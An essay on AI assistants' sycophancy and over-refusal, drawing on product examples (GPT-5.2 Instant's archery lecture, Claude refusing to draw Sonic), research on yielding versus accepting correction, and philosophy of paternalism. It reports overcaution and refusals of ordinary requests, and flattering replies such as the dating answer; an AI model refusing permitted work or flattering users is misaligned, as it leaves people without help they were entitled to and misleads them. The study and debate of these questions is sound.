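By early 2026, users were also complaining about over-assertion in the full sense. Alongside the GPT-4o announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that it still had to address unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on March 3, presents a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model as an answer to this feedback and compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, on several requests.

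In one example, a user requests help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant agrees, but immediately rules out helping anyone hit a real target at long range. It lists options it presents as safe, such as calculations with made-up numbers or a scene in a story, and gives the standard physics formulas. It then prompts the user to specify whether the question is about a game, a story, physics or real archery, but offers only a "safe version" in every case. GPT-5.3 Instant instead requests the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and speed, the distance and the wind. It calculates that an arrow leaving the bow at 91 meters per second would fly about 845 meters without air resistance, and gives 200 to 350 meters as a more realistic range.

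The first reply is a clear case of over-assertion. Archery is a common sport, and nothing in the request suggests harm. The caution also achieved little, since the reply included the formulas for range and air resistance that someone with bad intentions would need. Users readily report this kind of error because anyone who reads the reply can see the problem.

Another example shows the limits of correcting what users complain about. A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them that they are not broken. OpenAI considers this unhelpful and says the older model could come across as overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about people's feelings. GPT-5.3 Instant drops the opening line but still tells the user that dating in the city is harder for "high-quality people" and that they might not be the problem, though nothing in the question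 supports either claim. OpenAI presents this reply as an improvement, and it is less irritating, but it flatters the user almost as much as the old one.

Anthropic tested whether its newer models could recover from earlier sycophancy by having them take over real conversations between users and older versions of Claude partway through. A model in this position treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. The ideal score is probably well below 100%, because Anthropic had not selected conversations in which the earlier replies were bad, and some may have needed no correction.

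Anthropic attributes Haiku 4.5's higher score to training that emphasized pushback. In testing, it found that this pushback could sometimes feel excessive to users. It reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this probably explains that model's lower score. The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in other ways, and Anthropic does not say how often users found the pushback excessive or whether the objections they disliked were wrong.

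Testers could notice the pushback directly because it was unpleasant to receive. Reducing it led to a loss of course corrections, which Anthropic found only because it had built a special test for them. On another Anthropic evaluation, in which one model plays a user across a long conversation, Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. A developer with only that evaluation and its testers' reactions could have concluded that reducing pushback had no downside.

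Complaints of both kinds continued later in 2026. The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026) collects posts from the technology forum Hacker News in early September. One user reported that Claude had refused to draw Sonic the Hedgehog because the character is under copyright, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had complied. Another said that Claude wouldn't transcribe a handwritten sheet of punk lyrics. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT flatters people as much as ever ("glazing" is slang for excessive praise). The reporter ran five tests and came to a different conclusion, but five tests and a handful of posts are too little evidence to settle the matter.

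### How well the visibility argument holds up

Users can recognize over-deference, and they complain about flattery as well as lectures. OpenAI's April 2025 update drew immediate ridicule for its flattery, and the company withdrew it faster than it dealt with the preachiness of GPT-5.2 Instant.

The complaints better fit a narrower claim, that users notice errors that are obvious from a single reply, as both the flattery and the archery lecture were. None of the complaints described above came from someone whose assistant had written a competent letter but failed to mention a harmful clause. This is consistent with the visibility argument, but such complaints would also be missing if assistants rarely made these omissions. Showing that the omissions are not rare requires tests in which someone other than the user knows the right answer. When GPT-5.4-mini had no special instructions and a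 simulated user kept pressing it, about four in ten of its final answers were wrong. Some of those would have been wrong without any pressure, and few real users argue so persistently, but most who did would be unable to tell which answers to distrust.

Ratings and public complaints were also biased in different ways. Before the April update, ratings and return visits favored the more agreeable model, and complaints later exposed the problem. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, complaints pushed OpenAI back towards the warmer model, even though the company had measured less sycophancy in the new one. People seem to complain about whatever has recently become more noticeable, whether it is too much deference or too little. The bias towards agreement is clearer in the routine measurements that a developer checks before a release, when a mild increase in deference can look like an improvement and people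 outside the company can't yet criticize it.

### Why complaints do not reveal frequency

The number of complaints about an error depends on how many people use the model, how often it makes the error, how many users notice, and how many of those post about it. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If one in 100,000 of them had posted a complaint, that would have made 5,000 posts, enough to dominate a news cycle. Those posts could have come from an error that affected 5,000 people, all of whom complained, or from one that affected 50 million, of whom one in 10,000 complained.

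Complaints also don't allow a fair comparison between assistants. A model with ten times as many users can attract ten times as many complaints at the same error rate, and a single amusing screenshot may circulate for days. People who post on Hacker News are mostly interested in technology, and their requests probably differ from those of a tenant with a court form or a patient with a new diagnosis. Journalists and campaigners then select which cases to report. The AI Downside, for example, exists to document AI's drawbacks, so it has no reason to collect the thousands of ordinary requests that Claude answered without problems.

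Users can also notice a real error but misread its cause. One post in that collection was about a book of poetry that Claude had blocked, although the book had entered the US public domain on January 1, 2026. The block looked like prudishness, but another commenter explained that a copyright filter had stopped the text, apparently because nobody had updated the filter. The user lost the same help either way, but making the model less moralizing would not have fixed the problem.

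A developer could estimate the true rates more closely by having relevant experts check a random sample of conversations for both errors. The experts would need to see the documents the user had shared, and would still often have to guess what the user wanted. Asking users again weeks or months later would help with errors that come to light slowly. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a step in that direction. A follow-up survey might well reach the restaurant investor after they had discovered the five-year term. It would not help with the investor the assistant had wrongly talked out of the deal, who would still have the $20,000 and would probably say they were satisfied.

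## Reducing agreement without making the assistant contrary

A developer that finds its assistant too agreeable can train it to keep its position when users disagree, but those users are sometimes right. An assistant trained to resist every user would also ignore the restaurant investor who mentions a second savings account. Selectivity is the ability to resist users who are wrong while still agreeing with and learning from those who are right.

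### Why one agreement score misleads

A test that counts only how often a model agrees with mistaken users would give a perfect score to a model that disagreed with everyone. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* argues that evaluators should look for a cue from the user, a shift by the model towards the user, and a resulting loss of quality, rather than treat agreement itself as the target.

Measuring selectivity takes two rates. The rate of yielding when right is how often a model gives up a correct answer because a mistaken user disagrees. The rate of correcting when wrong is how often it replaces a wrong answer after a correct user disagrees. The table shows invented results for five assistants, each given objections from 100 mistaken users and 100 correct ones.

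| Assistant | Yields to mistaken users | Accepts correct users | Ends with the right answer (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always disagrees | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always agrees | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agreeable | 50 | 84 | 134 |
| Stubborn | 16 | 50 | 134 |
| Selective | 16 | 84 | 168 |

The stubborn assistant does as well as the selective one when tested only on mistaken users, but no better than the agreeable one across all 200 users. In signal detection terms, the agreeable and stubborn assistants differ only in their criterion, while the selective one has greater sensitivity (d′).

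Whether the agreeable or the stubborn assistant does better depends on how often users are right. If 160 of the 200 objections were correct, the agreeable assistant would end with about 154 right answers and the stubborn one with about 114. If only 40 were correct, the figures would be reversed. A developer who doesn't know which case is closer to real use can't tell whether making a model firmer has improved it.

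Matters of opinion need a different check because they have no right answer. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave a small Llama model opposite opinions in separate conversations. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies. It had a stable preference for books, which would have looked like sycophancy if only the first opinion had been tested. On cats and dogs, it mostly agreed with whatever the user said.

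### Stubbornness after training against sycophancy

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training against sycophancy makes models reject valid corrections. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered wrongly, a user suggested the right answer while admitting to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on examples of disagreement with mistaken users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

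The study compared this training with a prompt to think step by step, reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, and its own method, SMART. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5, one of three models tested. Qwen2.5 answered 56.7% of questions correctly when they contained no false claim.

| Method | Answered correctly despite a user's false claim | Accepted a valid correction |
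|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Step-by-step prompt | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reward for the final answer | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The step-by-step prompt did well on corrections because the model tended to build the user's suggestion into its reasoning, whether or not it was true. SMART did best on both measures. For each question it generates many lines of reasoning, with more branches where the model is uncertain. It then rewards each step by how much the step reduces uncertainty, H, about the correct answer:

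reward for a step = H(before the step) − H(after the step)

If a step narrows four equally likely answers to two, H falls from 2 bits to 1, so its reward is 1 before the method rescales the rewards, while a step that doesn't narrow the answers gets no reward.

These results do not include how often the untreated models accepted corrections, so we cannot tell how much each method raised or lowered that rate. The models are also small and dated, and SMART carried over only partly to new situations. When users challenged a Llama model that had been trained on questions containing false claims, 31.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 51.6% in the main test.

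It is also debatable whether a model should accept a hesitant suggestion that comes with no reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that an update should be judged by the support the model had for it at the time, because an unsupported guess can be true by chance. By that standard, some of the rejections that Beigi and colleagues counted were reasonable.

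### Pressure and evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by giving the model a reason to change its answer. In the first turn of its two-turn test, the model answers a question about a common misconception, an obscure fact, a claim to check or a numerical problem. If the answer is right, the user proposes a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. If the answer is wrong, the next message contains a reference note that supports the right one.

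Of the four small open models in the study, three gave up 50% to 74% of their right answers under pressure, while Qwen3 gave up 17%. All four corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after seeing the note. They corrected fewer when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion, with Gemma's rate falling from 60% to 45%.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model to keep right answers under pressure. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became worse at using evidence from the reference note, the user or both. In the most lopsided case, a Llama model checking claims yielded 32.9 percentage points less often but also made corrections from reference notes 53.7 points less often. Training models only to accept evidence often had the opposite effect. On numerical problems, the same Llama model made corrections 15 points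 more often but also yielded 11.7 points more often.

Training on both goals together helped, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues also found the trade-off when they fine-tuned models on good answers alone and when they used steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes.

One reason may be that the two behaviors rely on many of the same model components. For each behavior, Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons and 50 attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most. On the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of the neurons and 26 to 35 of the heads were the same for both behaviors. Pressure and evidence also moved the models' internal activity in similar directions, with a cosine typically about 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

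Ma and colleagues tried to separate the directions by subtracting from each the part that lies along the other:

v′(yielding) = v(yielding) − projection of v(yielding) onto v(updating)

With this change, 10 of 36 steering settings improved the use of evidence without increasing yielding, compared with 5 before. The gains were modest. The best Llama 3.1 setting reduced yielding by 9.4 points and raised corrections from notes by 4.5 points and from users by 1.5. Gemma's best result came without the separation.

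Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in much stronger models. On questions where half of the suggestions were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78%. Opus 5 would probably score far higher on a test where users were always mistaken. But when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. System prompts that warned models only about deferring to the user also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

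One proposed explanation for this agreement is that models treat any claim in the conversation as evidence and give too much weight to unsupported claims from the user. Seeking the user's approval seems to matter less, at least for factual questions, because telling models that only a factual grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference.

### Separate scores for reward models

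Reward models, which score answers during training, show the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used only questions on which a reward model preferred the right answer when the user suggested no answer. They then added a user's suggestion and recorded how often the reward model favored agreeing with it.

| Reward model | Agreed with wrong users | Agreed with right users |
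|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The AllenAI model has the best score when the user is right and nearly the worst when the user is wrong. By the formula for d′, it is about as sensitive as Skywork-Qwen-8B (2.4 against 2.5) but agrees much more readily. Greater capability improved both scores in the two Skywork-Qwen models, which share a training method. The larger one agrees less with wrong users and more with right ones, which raises d′ from about 1.2 to 2.5.

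Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting a single direction from the reward models' internal activity. The same technique reduced the models' biases about answer length, but it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

### Room to reconsider

Whether challenging a model's answer helps or harms can depend on the length of the model's reply. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them reply before giving a final answer. The challenge included no evidence, so any improvement had to come from the model checking its own work.

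| Longest reply allowed to Qwen3-4B | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens (roughly 70 words) | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens (roughly 770 words) | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With more room, the model here corrected far more wrong answers but also abandoned slightly more right ones. On a set of school science questions, corrections rose from 21.3% to 49.6%, while the share of right answers abandoned stayed at 3.6%.

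Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

and the challenge helps when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even point was about 76%, and its accuracy was 66%. A model that is right 95% of the time has far more to lose, because it must correct its wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones. An excellent model can therefore lose accuracy from a small tendency to back down.

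The usual countermeasures were not selective in this study either. Steering could stop Qwen3-4B from abandoning any right answers, but it also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee's test took the model's answers before it could reason, so it does not show how steering would affect full replies. An instruction not to change answers without a reason had no measurable effect, although Lee tried it only with short replies.

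Lee concludes that the tension between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from tests that cut models off before they finish reasoning. That may explain some of the trade-offs in other studies, but the experiment covered only four small models and one form of challenge. The finding also suggests a risk for operators who limit an assistant to a sentence or two, since the assistant may change its answer without properly checking it when a user asks "Are you sure?"

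An apology doesn't reliably show that a model has changed its answer. OLMo-2, another of the models, opened about 80% of its long replies by conceding to the user, but it abandoned only about 20% of its right answers. A test that counted apologies would have greatly overstated how often it abandoned them. Still, a user who reads "You're right" followed by the original answer may be confused about the assistant's position.

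### Training on correct and mistaken users

One-sided training data can teach a model to agree or disagree by habit. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a data set of arithmetic problems in which users always supply the correct answer and the assistant confirms it. A model trained on these examples learns to confirm wrong answers as well.

Data meant to reduce sycophancy can include too few cases where the user is right. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used training pairs in which the user always prefers a wrong answer, and taught the model to respond as if the user had stated no preference. That should protect the model from mistaken users, but it gives it no practice in using a correct suggestion. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which covers models that process sound, used a training set with both situations: 3,750 examples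 aimed at misleading feedback and 1,250 at helpful corrections.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared one-sided and balanced training. They had two small models debate trivia questions, branching into several possible replies at each turn. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus any points earned by the replies that followed from it, so a correct reply that led to two more correct ones scored 3. They discarded surplus examples of resistance so that resisting and accepting appeared equally often, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

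When another model argued for false claims, the original Llama-3.1-70B adopted them 61% of the time. Training only on resistance cut this to 15%, and balanced training cut it to 23%, so resistance-only training looked better on this test. But on a second test, with equal numbers of good and bad arguments, resistance-only training made models reject both. Balanced training did best on the second test, with an average accuracy of 63.9% across three models, compared with 48.9% for the original versions.

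Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that the balanced models changed their answers when they assigned a high probability to the proposed answer and a low one to their own. The other speaker's apparent confidence mattered less. An assistant that worked this way would give little weight to a user's annoyance.

Using equal numbers of examples where the user is right and where the user is wrong is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows how often users are right, but this balance may not match real conversations. Balancing the preference data may also come too late. Yang and colleagues found that models were already highly sycophantic before they learned from preferences, and therefore recommend addressing sycophancy in the data for every stage of training.

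### Warmth training and accuracy

Developers can also accidentally make an assistant more deferential when they change its manner. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while preserving their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

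On average, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. A developer who relied on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics would have missed the problem, because the warm models did about as well on them as the originals, except that the smallest one did worse on general knowledge.

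To check whether fine-tuning itself was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the warm style was probably the cause.

Deference cannot explain the whole increase in errors, because errors rose even when the user had stated no opinion. The study also did not test users who were correct, and warm models might accept valid corrections more readily. It does not show that warmth must reduce accuracy, and requests for warmth in a system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects. But a change of tone evidently needs the same paired testing as a change in how readily a model objects. Anthropic's experience with softening Claude's pushback also suggests this.

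### How much of the trade-off is avoidable

Some errors are unavoidable because a correct user and a mistaken one may send the same message. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the assistant is 70% sure of one, and users pick the right answer 60% of the time. If a user names the other answer, Bayes' rule lowers the assistant's confidence to about 61%. It should keep its answer, but it will be wrong in about 39% of such cases. Making it firmer or more agreeable cannot remove that risk. If it had enough information to start out 95% sure, and was right that often, the risk would fall to about 7%.

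The trade-offs in these studies are larger than this limit requires. Shared mechanisms make it harder to reduce both errors, but some methods did so, including SMART and balanced training. Even in the study by Ma and colleagues, joint training on obscure facts made Llama 3.1 yield 46.9 points less often and correct itself 13.5 to 20.1 points more often.

Models also often contain the information needed for a correct answer but don't use it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found that in 12 open models, many of the attention heads that help mark a statement as false are also active when the model agrees with a user's false belief. Switching off these shared heads in a small Gemma model raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts barely changed. For facts like these, the model needs to use the information it already has when it replies, rather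 than learn more.

It is much less clear how far any of this applies to plans. Most of the tests use factual questions with an answer key, and in the reference-note test the evidence always supports the right answer. The restaurant investor is the main source of information about their own savings and goals, and the assistant usually can't check what they say. Habitually discounting users' claims would therefore do more harm when giving advice than when answering trivia questions. Better handling of facts may not reduce flattery. When Shapira and colleagues disabled a small set of weights that supported factual sycophancy, they found no consistent effect on inflated praise or excessive validation.

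A paired test for plans could use two versions of the restaurant letter, identical except that the contract locks the money in for five years in one and allows withdrawal at any time in the other. A selective assistant would point out the lock-in if the user had overlooked it, and would not invent a similar worry about the flexible contract. Other pairs could add or remove the second savings account. People would still have to judge which concerns each user would have wanted to hear, and they would agree on that less often than on the answer to a trivia question.

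## When concern for the user becomes paternalism

An assistant can judge a plan correctly and still treat the user badly. If the assistant is right that the restaurant investor should keep their emergency savings, it has a reason to say so, but not necessarily the right to keep pressing the point, withhold the letter or write a different one. Philosophers have long argued about how far one person may go in protecting another from their own choices, and doctors face the same problem with patients.

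### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. He thought the person's own good was a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to compel or punish them.

Under Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them. An assistant that argues against a user's impulse purchases isn't being paternalistic if the user asked it to, because the user has consented. Refusing to help a user hide an investment from their spouse isn't paternalistic either, because the refusal is meant to protect the spouse.

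The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a view now called soft paternalism. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005), he thought the law should never stop people from harming themselves through a sufficiently voluntary choice, but could protect them from choices that were not substantially voluntary. Soft paternalism also permits a brief intervention to find out which kind of choice someone is making. Hard paternalism overrides choices that are both informed and voluntary.

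Mill's best-known example is a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill says the bystander should warn them and let them decide. In the restaurant case, asking whether the investor has noticed the five-year term is at most soft paternalism, but withholding the letter after they have read and accepted the term is hard paternalism.

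Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. An investor who wants easy access to their money but chooses a five-year lock-in has picked the wrong means. One who cares more about helping a friend than about financial security has an unusual priority, but may not be mistaken. An assistant can often detect a mistake about means by comparing an investment's terms with what the user says they want, but it has no similar way to check the user's priorities.

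Soft paternalism permits interference only with choices that aren't voluntary, but it can still justify a great deal of interference. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, lists Feinberg's conditions for a voluntary choice, which include knowing the relevant facts, being free of coercion and emotional disturbance, and having thought carefully. Few decisions meet all of them. Begon warns that people who distrust a group's choices may be too quick to call those choices involuntary. An assistant could likewise find some gap in almost any user's knowledge and ask questions before drafting every letter. Including a single question with the draft would usually be enough.

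### Informing, pressing and withholding

The seven responses to the investor affect their choice in different ways.

| Response | Effect on the user's choice | When it becomes paternalistic |
|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | None, unless the user lacks a fact | The assistant hides a fact to spare the user worry |
| Comply and state a concern | Informs | The assistant repeats the concern to wear the user down |
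| Ask a question | Checks what the user knows | The assistant withholds the draft until the user gives a good enough answer |
| Propose an alternative | Adds an option | The assistant steers the user by how it presents the options |
| Redirect | Withholds the letter and presses another course | The assistant does it for the user's own good, without consent |
| Refuse | Withholds the letter | The same |
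| Act unasked | Takes the decision away | The same |

Stating a relevant fact is the easiest response to defend. Mill defends labelling poisons because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. Dworkin says that a health warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy.

Even giving someone good reasons can be disrespectful. Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that it can be paternalistic if it comes from distrust of the person's ability to find or weigh those reasons themselves. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that such persuasion can be wrong, but only because it goes against the person's will. Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because it implies that the other person can't judge well for themselves.

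Tsai's account is hard to apply to an assistant, because it is unclear whether a language model can distrust anyone. Cornell's is easier, because it depends on what the words imply to the reader. "Section 4 locks the money in for five years" implies only that the user may have missed a clause, whereas "Have you really thought about this?" suggests that they are careless. If the user has said they don't want to discuss the risk again, raising it goes against their will, however politely the assistant does it.

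An assistant can also steer a user without arguing. Dworkin notes that people are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. An assistant could influence the investor in the same way, by choosing which statistic to give or by putting the cautious letter first. Dworkin suggests that a hidden influence limits autonomy if the person would reject it on learning about it, so that it would stop working. A useful test, then, is whether the assistant could tell the user what it is doing. It could say, "I put the $5,000 version first because I think it is safer," but admitting that it had secretly softened the acceptance letter would defeat the purpose.

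### Refusing when other help is available

An assistant's refusal doesn't prevent the investment, since the user can try another chatbot or write the letter themselves. So the refusal may not seem to interfere with their liberty at all.

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, compares two versions of a story. Fatima is losing her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs. In one version, her friend Rob keeps her from a concert by hiding her car keys. In the other, she needs to borrow Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Rob violates Fatima's property rights only in the first version. An assistant that refuses a request is more like Rob in the second.

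Groll argues that Rob wrongs Fatima in both versions. In his view, competent adults have a right that no one else act purely for their good without their authorization. He exempts surprise parties and gifts because people normally assume the recipient would welcome them. An assistant can't assume that a user who has just asked for the letter would welcome a refusal.

Mill thinks people may avoid someone whose conduct they consider foolish, and may do optional favors for others instead, because they have their own freedom to exercise. This is a weak defense of an assistant that refuses to help, because that freedom belongs to the developer. The developer can choose to sell an assistant that never writes investment letters, but it is harder to defend one that writes them for everyone except users whose plans it considers unwise.

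A refusal can also limit a user's liberty when other options exist. Mill objected to taxing alcohol just to discourage drinking, because a higher price amounts to a ban for anyone who can't afford it. Similarly, a refusal may delay the investor by only a minute, but the tenant with the Monday hearing may have no time to find help elsewhere. If all the leading assistants followed the same rule, switching between them wouldn't help. A refusal interferes more with liberty the harder it is to get help elsewhere, but Groll's argument suggests that it can be disrespectful even when other help is easy to find.

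### Facts, means and values

*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four ways for a doctor to advise a patient, using the example of a recently divorced 43-year-old woman with early breast cancer who has gone back to work. Three of the four imagined doctors recommend removing the tumor and giving radiation, while the informative doctor sets out the options without choosing. The doctors differ most over chemotherapy, for which the evidence at the time was mixed.

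| Model | Assumption about the patient's values | Advice on chemotherapy | Equivalent in the restaurant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | They are objective, and the doctor shares them | Have it, because a few hard months may add years of life | Withhold the letter for the user's own good |
| Informative | The patient already knows them | No recommendation, but a summary of the studies and an offer to enroll her in a trial | Point out the five-year term and write the letter |
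| Interpretive | They may be unclear or in conflict | Skip it, because it doesn't fit what she wants from the next few months | Suggest that $5,000 would help the friend and preserve some savings |
| Deliberative | They can change through discussion | Join a trial, partly to help future patients | Argue that security should matter more to the user than helping a friend |

Doctors with the same evidence can disagree about chemotherapy because they start from different values or different ideas about whose values count. An assistant that tells a user the sensible choice is to decline a contract likewise mixes a fact about the contract with a judgment about how much security is worth.

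Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. People are often unsure what they want, and can reflect on and revise their desires. In this view, autonomy involves examining one's values, and a good doctor helps patients do that by persuading them without imposing a decision. Emanuel and Emanuel acknowledge the objections that doctors have no special knowledge of which values matter most and that patients come for treatment, not moral discussion. They also admit that deliberative doctors may sometimes lapse into paternalism.

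Those objections are stronger against a general-purpose assistant. Emanuel and Emanuel point out that patients choose doctors partly for the doctors' values, and they limit the discussion to values related to health. An assistant used by hundreds of millions of people could promote the same priorities to all of them, on every subject. Emanuel and Emanuel also accept the informative model for one-off visits, such as to a walk-in center, where the doctor can't get to know the patient. Many conversations with an assistant are more like those visits than like years with a family doctor.

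By default, an assistant can reasonably assert relevant facts freely and judge means against the user's stated goals. It can help users work out what they want, but should argue for particular values only when they invite it to. But Emanuel and Emanuel warn that under the interpretive model, a hurried doctor may impose their own values while claiming to express the patient's, and an overwhelmed patient may accept them. An assistant that tells the investor "what you really want is security" could make the same mistake.

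### The argument for speaking once and then helping

An assistant with a concern about a request should state it once and then do what the user asked. The decision is the user's, because they will live with the result and know their own aims and circumstances better than the assistant does. They can decide well only with the relevant facts, so the assistant should first supply any important ones they seem to lack. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, includes a principle based on similar reasoning.

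Mill points out that outsiders who overrule someone's private decision must rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for that person. "Restaurants often fail" is one such presumption. The investor may have read this restaurant's accounts and know how they would feel about losing the money or turning down a friend.

None of this limits the assistant to a single warning, and Mill allowed people to force unwanted advice on others. The case for stopping after one warning is that repeating it adds pressure but no information, though a newly discovered clause still counts as a separate concern. *Position* (2026), which argues for training assistants to promote well-being, cites research showing that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance. Users may also stop reading warnings, as the research on medical alerts suggests.

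The argument from knowledge becomes weaker as assistants improve. Dworkin's earlier essay *Paternalism* distinguishes two arguments in Mill, one about consequences and one about the value of free choice itself. Arguments about consequences create only a presumption against interference. If an assistant could reliably predict which investments a user would regret, the expected-cost rule might favor refusing to help with them. Only the value of choosing for oneself would then count against refusal, either as a right or as part of what makes a life go well.

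### Objections to the argument

A user's choice usually affects other people. If the investor loses the savings, their children may suffer too. Mill anticipated this objection and answered that a choice stops being private when it breaks a definite obligation to someone else, such as supporting a family or repaying a debt. The investor would have such an obligation to a spouse who owned half the money. But if any effect on others justified a refusal, users would have little left to decide for themselves, because almost every choice affects somebody.

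Users may also know their aims less well than the argument assumes. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Dawn, an assistant that infers people's motives from their computer activity. Dawn observed 12 people for at least four days and then proposed ways to help them. Participants rated its proposals as better at meeting their underlying needs than proposals from an assistant that didn't infer motives, and just as useful right away. For someone writing a project report, Dawn offered to divide the work into small steps with breaks, while the other assistant offered an outline with sources.

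Dawn's success is a reason to offer such help, but not to replace what the user requested with it. Someone with a report due tomorrow may need the outline, even if their work habits are the deeper problem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and found that the system tended to read too much into people's behavior. One participant thought some of its conclusions sounded "dramatized".

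Impaired judgment is a more serious exception. Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* gives intoxication, ignorance and serious psychological disorders as standard examples of conditions that make an action less voluntary. Mill made exceptions for people who are delirious or too agitated to think properly. Suppose the investor writes that they haven't slept for four days and that the restaurant will make them a billionaire. The assistant has good reason to suggest waiting and talking to someone they trust, and may hold off on the letter. Soft paternalism permits this pause, and the investor would lose little by waiting if the offer stayed open.

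But an assistant has only the user's words to go on, and an enthusiastic person may sound much like a manic one. Begon also cites Arneson's observation that some people value being impulsive. Excitement alone therefore does not justify a delay, and the assistant should require stronger signs of impairment to withhold help than to express concern.

Children and teenagers are another exception, since Mill's principle applies only to adults. Groll describes a father who won't let his 10-year-old daughter go to a loud concert without earplugs, and finds nothing wrong with this if the father is entitled to decide and decides well. An assistant has no parental authority and may not know the user's age, though some developers set special rules for teenagers. Begon cites work arguing that even people who can't make fully competent decisions should have some freedom. A 15-year-old who wants a harsh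 review of their short story doesn't need the same protection as one planning a dangerous diet.

The last objection is that an assistant may have shaped the preferences it is supposed to respect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with one of three language models. The models made no recommendations and left the decision to them, but participants' average value priorities still shifted temporarily towards a more personal focus with all three. Participants rated the conversations favorably, and their ratings did not reflect the shift. The dilemmas were not their own, so the effect could be larger or smaller when people discuss their own divorce or career change.

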